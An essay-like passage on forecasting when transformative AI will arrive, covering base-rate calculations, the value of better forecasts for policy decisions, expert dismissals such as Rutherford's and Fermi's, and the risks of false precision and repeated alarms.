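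The starting probability for transformative AI depends heavily on the comparison used. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so a given century has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky argued that this century is unusual in several ways, including how much the economy has grown recently, but he accepted that a starting probability of about one in 1,000 was still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

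Another comparison uses only how long people have been trying. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year but nobody knows what it is. If people would have guessed 1/*k* for the first year, and have since failed for *n* years, the chance that they succeed within the next *m* years is

P = *m*/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 people had been trying for 65 years. If *k* is 100, the chance of success in the next 15 years was 15/179, or about 8%. The chance was 19% with *k* at 2 and 1% with *k* at 1,000. If people had been failing for 5,000 years, it would have been 0.3% with *k* at 100. A much more elaborate version of this calculation, in a report for Open Philanthropy, also gave 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

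Karnofsky's own estimates were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A forecaster could get most of the 2036 figure from the history of failed attempts alone, but most of the 2100 figure has to come from evidence about AI itself. Karnofsky was especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier because the economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while the AI he had in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more.

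His larger claim about the century also depends on more than the arrival of AI. He gave at least a 50% chance that humans would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could then build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying two-thirds by a half twice gives 17%. A novelist's success rate in predicting technology provides almost no evidence about the last two steps.

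The reader was right that the writers' record can't give us a probability for transformative AI, but the alternative comparisons don't make that probability negligible. AI has also improved faster since 2021 than most forecasters expected, which makes dramatic forecasts of its abilities much easier to believe. There is still little evidence for dramatic forecasts of its effect on the economy.

An argument from high stakes can also support too many causes. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify acting, and anyone can claim that their cause will decide humanity's future. Karnofsky acknowledged that many people have claimed this and that most of them must have been wrong. A fixed budget provides some protection because money spent on one danger can't go to another, so a forecast of disaster has to be more convincing than forecasts of other dangers.

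### What is a better forecast worth?

Better information is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for a technology that might arrive within ten years. If the technology does arrive by then, preparing avoids a loss of 20. The rough forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival, and a careful study would change that to either 15% or 45%, with equal probability.

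If preparing costs 1, the government should prepare at any probability above 5%. It will prepare whether the study gives a probability of 15% or 45%, so the study has no value for this decision.

If preparing costs 5, it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. The government would therefore prepare based on the rough forecast of 30%, for an average gain of 0.30 × 20 − 5 = 1. With the study, it would prepare if the answer is 45%, gaining an average of 0.45 × 20 − 5 = 4, and not prepare if the answer is 15%, gaining 0. The average gain with the study is 2, which is 1 more than with the rough forecast, so the study is worth up to 1.

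| Cost of preparing | Probability needed | Average gain without the study | Average gain with it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 30% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 40% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study is worth most when preparing costs 6, because the rough forecast then gives the government no reason to favor either preparing or not preparing. It is worth nothing when preparing costs so little or so much that the right decision is already clear.

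These figures assume that the government loses nothing by waiting for the study. Suppose instead that preparing costs 5 and that, because of the delay, the preparations come too late in a quarter of the cases where the technology arrives. Preparing after a result of 45% then gains only 0.45 × 15 − 5 = 1.75, and the average gain with the study falls to 0.875. The government would do slightly better to act on the rough forecast at once.

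### Which decisions need a date?

Some decisions depend only on whether the technology might arrive soon. For instance, a government could pay a small team to plan for sudden mass unemployment, or require AI companies to report dangerous abilities. These measures cost little compared with the possible losses, so they make sense whether the chance of early arrival is 10% or 50%.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that decisions about transformative AI shouldn't wait for experts to agree. He accepted that the people discussing it were a small, insular group who might be deluding themselves. But no established field studies the question, and creating one could take decades. He compared waiting for such a field to letting greenhouse gas emissions rise until climate science had matured. He also thought that publicising the idea was the best way to attract critics who could find its flaws.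 That is a good reason to investigate and publish, but a much weaker reason to take expensive measures that are hard to reverse.

Other decisions depend on the order of events. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which slows Chinese AI companies but also encourages China to build its own chip industry. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, pointed out in 2026 that the policy could backfire if transformative AI arrives as late as 2035. Its success depends mainly on whether transformative AI arrives before Chinese chipmakers catch up. A forecaster who is five years early about both will still get the order right. But forecasts of order can also be wrong. In 2016, AI researchers overestimated future progress in robotics and underestimated progress in systems that write.

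Decisions about long projects are the most sensitive to dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so he thinks a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the author could instead do something immediately useful worth 60% of the book's full value, writing the book would still be better unless the chance of arrival within five years were above 40%. One reader of Ord's argument gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. An author who accepted that figure, and thought the book would be useless afterwards, should choose the quick project.

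### Planning for many dates at once

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than choose between early and late ones. His reason is that well-informed people from several fields have disagreed for years, and nobody is in a good position to judge who is right. His own median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between three and 100 years from now.

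Even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. His forecast put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

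Planning for a wide range of arrival dates means doing some work that should pay off quickly, in case AI arrives while governments are least prepared, and some that can take a decade, such as training researchers or founding an organisation. Ord suspects that the world does too little of the quick work and that people already worried about AI do too little of the slow work. The reader who expected AI research to be automated soon disagreed about the slow work, arguing that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's and that most work aimed at early arrival would remain useful if AI came later.

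Another reader objected that Ord's milestones were too vague. Ord was thinking of AI powerful enough to take over the world, make half of all people permanently unemployable or double the pace of technological progress. AI could reach these milestones at very different times, and people might argue for years about whether it had reached them.

Ord replied that with a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs, forecasters have to work out which jobs make up the last 1%. Some of those may stay with people for legal reasons, which have little to do with how long governments have to prepare. This is a good reason to use the loose definition for planning, but forecasters who never name anything checkable can't learn from their mistakes. Ord's broad forecast would be easier to test if it came with precise forecasts of a few earlier steps.

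Forecasts with wide ranges are hard to test even when the technology is perfectly defined. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 and another gives 20%. Neither outcome would settle whose judgement to trust, because arrival by then is 2.5 times as likely under the first forecast, and non-arrival is only 1.6 times as likely under the second.

### When experts say it can't be done

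Confident dismissals by experts are another kind of rough forecast. Ord's book *The Precipice* and an essay by Yudkowsky both use famous mistakes to argue against relying on such dismissals.

Ord concludes that experts' dismissals of a technology are a reason to be sceptical of it, but not to bet our lives against it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew two years later.

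*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply published in 2020, accepts that conclusion but argues that the cases are weaker evidence than they look. Szilard looked for a way to release atomic energy partly because Rutherford's remark had annoyed him, so the timing was not a coincidence. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. The Wright story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908, and he may have made the original remark out of frustration without meaning it as a forecast.

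When colleagues asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Fermi's probability may have been reasonable, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will give 10% to some events that then happen, but the word "remote" could have led a listener to do nothing.

Readers of the reply defended the original examples. One thought Rutherford's accidental role made the discovery more surprising, since he could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire it. Another pointed out that Fermi had still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one.

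A more serious weakness is how people found these cases. Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all drew on the same few examples, which *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests they chose because the examples supported their point. If experts had confidently dismissed 10,000 ideas and been right about 99% of them, they would still have made 100 mistakes, leaving plenty of examples to choose from. Kokotajlo answered that hand-picked cases can be informative if the list they come from is short. If aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of the 100 most important inventions, then at least 2% of such inventions took almost everyone by surprise. That minimum doesn't show that experts are usually wrong.

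Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of expert dismissals, but Yudkowsky's essay describes a quick test of whether a dismissal rests on much thought. An expert who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to name several things that won't happen in the next two years. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far away, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was that AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test on which the best result was then between 50% and 60%. Within months, a new system reached about 70%. The forecast hadn't failed, but the margin was shrinking quickly.

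### What can go wrong with rough numbers

A precise number can make a guess look like a measurement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), say that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the prediction seriously. They were writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but forecasts of timing can have the same problem. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* explains why data often can't help. A trend in deaths caused by AI so far would suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

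Acting on false precision can be worse than acting on an honest guess. Suppose the study in the earlier example returned 15% or 45% at random, while the true chance was still 30%. If preparing costs 5, a government that trusted the study would prepare only half the time and gain 0.5 on average, half of what it would gain by ignoring the study.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it rules out precautions that are worth taking only if the danger is real. One reader also noted that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary.

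People also copy one another's forecasts, which can make one opinion look like many. Karnofsky acknowledged that he and his colleagues began with vague arguments picked up mostly from other people, and often relied on their impressions of what those people thought. Copying can also lose details, as when 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats Fermi's "remote possibility" without his figure of ten per cent. One remedy is for forecasters to publish the number they reached before adjusting it towards other people's views.

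People copy each other's calm as well as each other's alarm. Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Widespread calm about a technology may likewise mean only that people are copying one another.

Rough forecasts also let people believe whatever suits them. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Forecasters face the same temptation. Luu thought nearly all of Karnofsky's mistakes and generous readings favoured the conclusion Karnofsky already held. Karnofsky warned against relying only on AI researchers, comparing this to asking solar-energy or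 oil companies to forecast climate change. Writing down in advance which forecast would justify which action makes it harder to adjust the number afterwards.

Repeated early alarms can also make people tire of warnings, because even a good forecaster will raise many alarms that come to nothing. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% every year, and preparing costs 1 a year and avoids a loss of 20 if the disaster happens. Preparing saves 2 a year on average, so it is worth the cost, but nothing happens in nine years out of ten. The chance of five quiet years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If people then become so tired of warnings that preparing prevents only half as much damage, it saves 1 a year on average, which just covers its cost.

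Many news reports wrongly treated the year in AI 2027 as a firm prediction, and Ord worries that people may dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly. A co-author explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He later moved it to 2028, but changing the nearly finished story would have been a lot of work. A critic thought a later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. Another reader answered that people who see a serious danger should warn others that it might come early, even if it probably won't. The team's latest forecasts have moved back towards 2027, so the date may still turn out to be a good one.

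Forecasters lose more trust when they move a date without admitting the mistake. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and much later he denied having made any predictions.

AI has had fewer false alarms of this kind than people often think. According to the history Karnofsky cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. To avoid another false alarm, Ord advises giving a range instead of a year, for example by saying transformative AI could arrive before 2030 and probably will before 2040.
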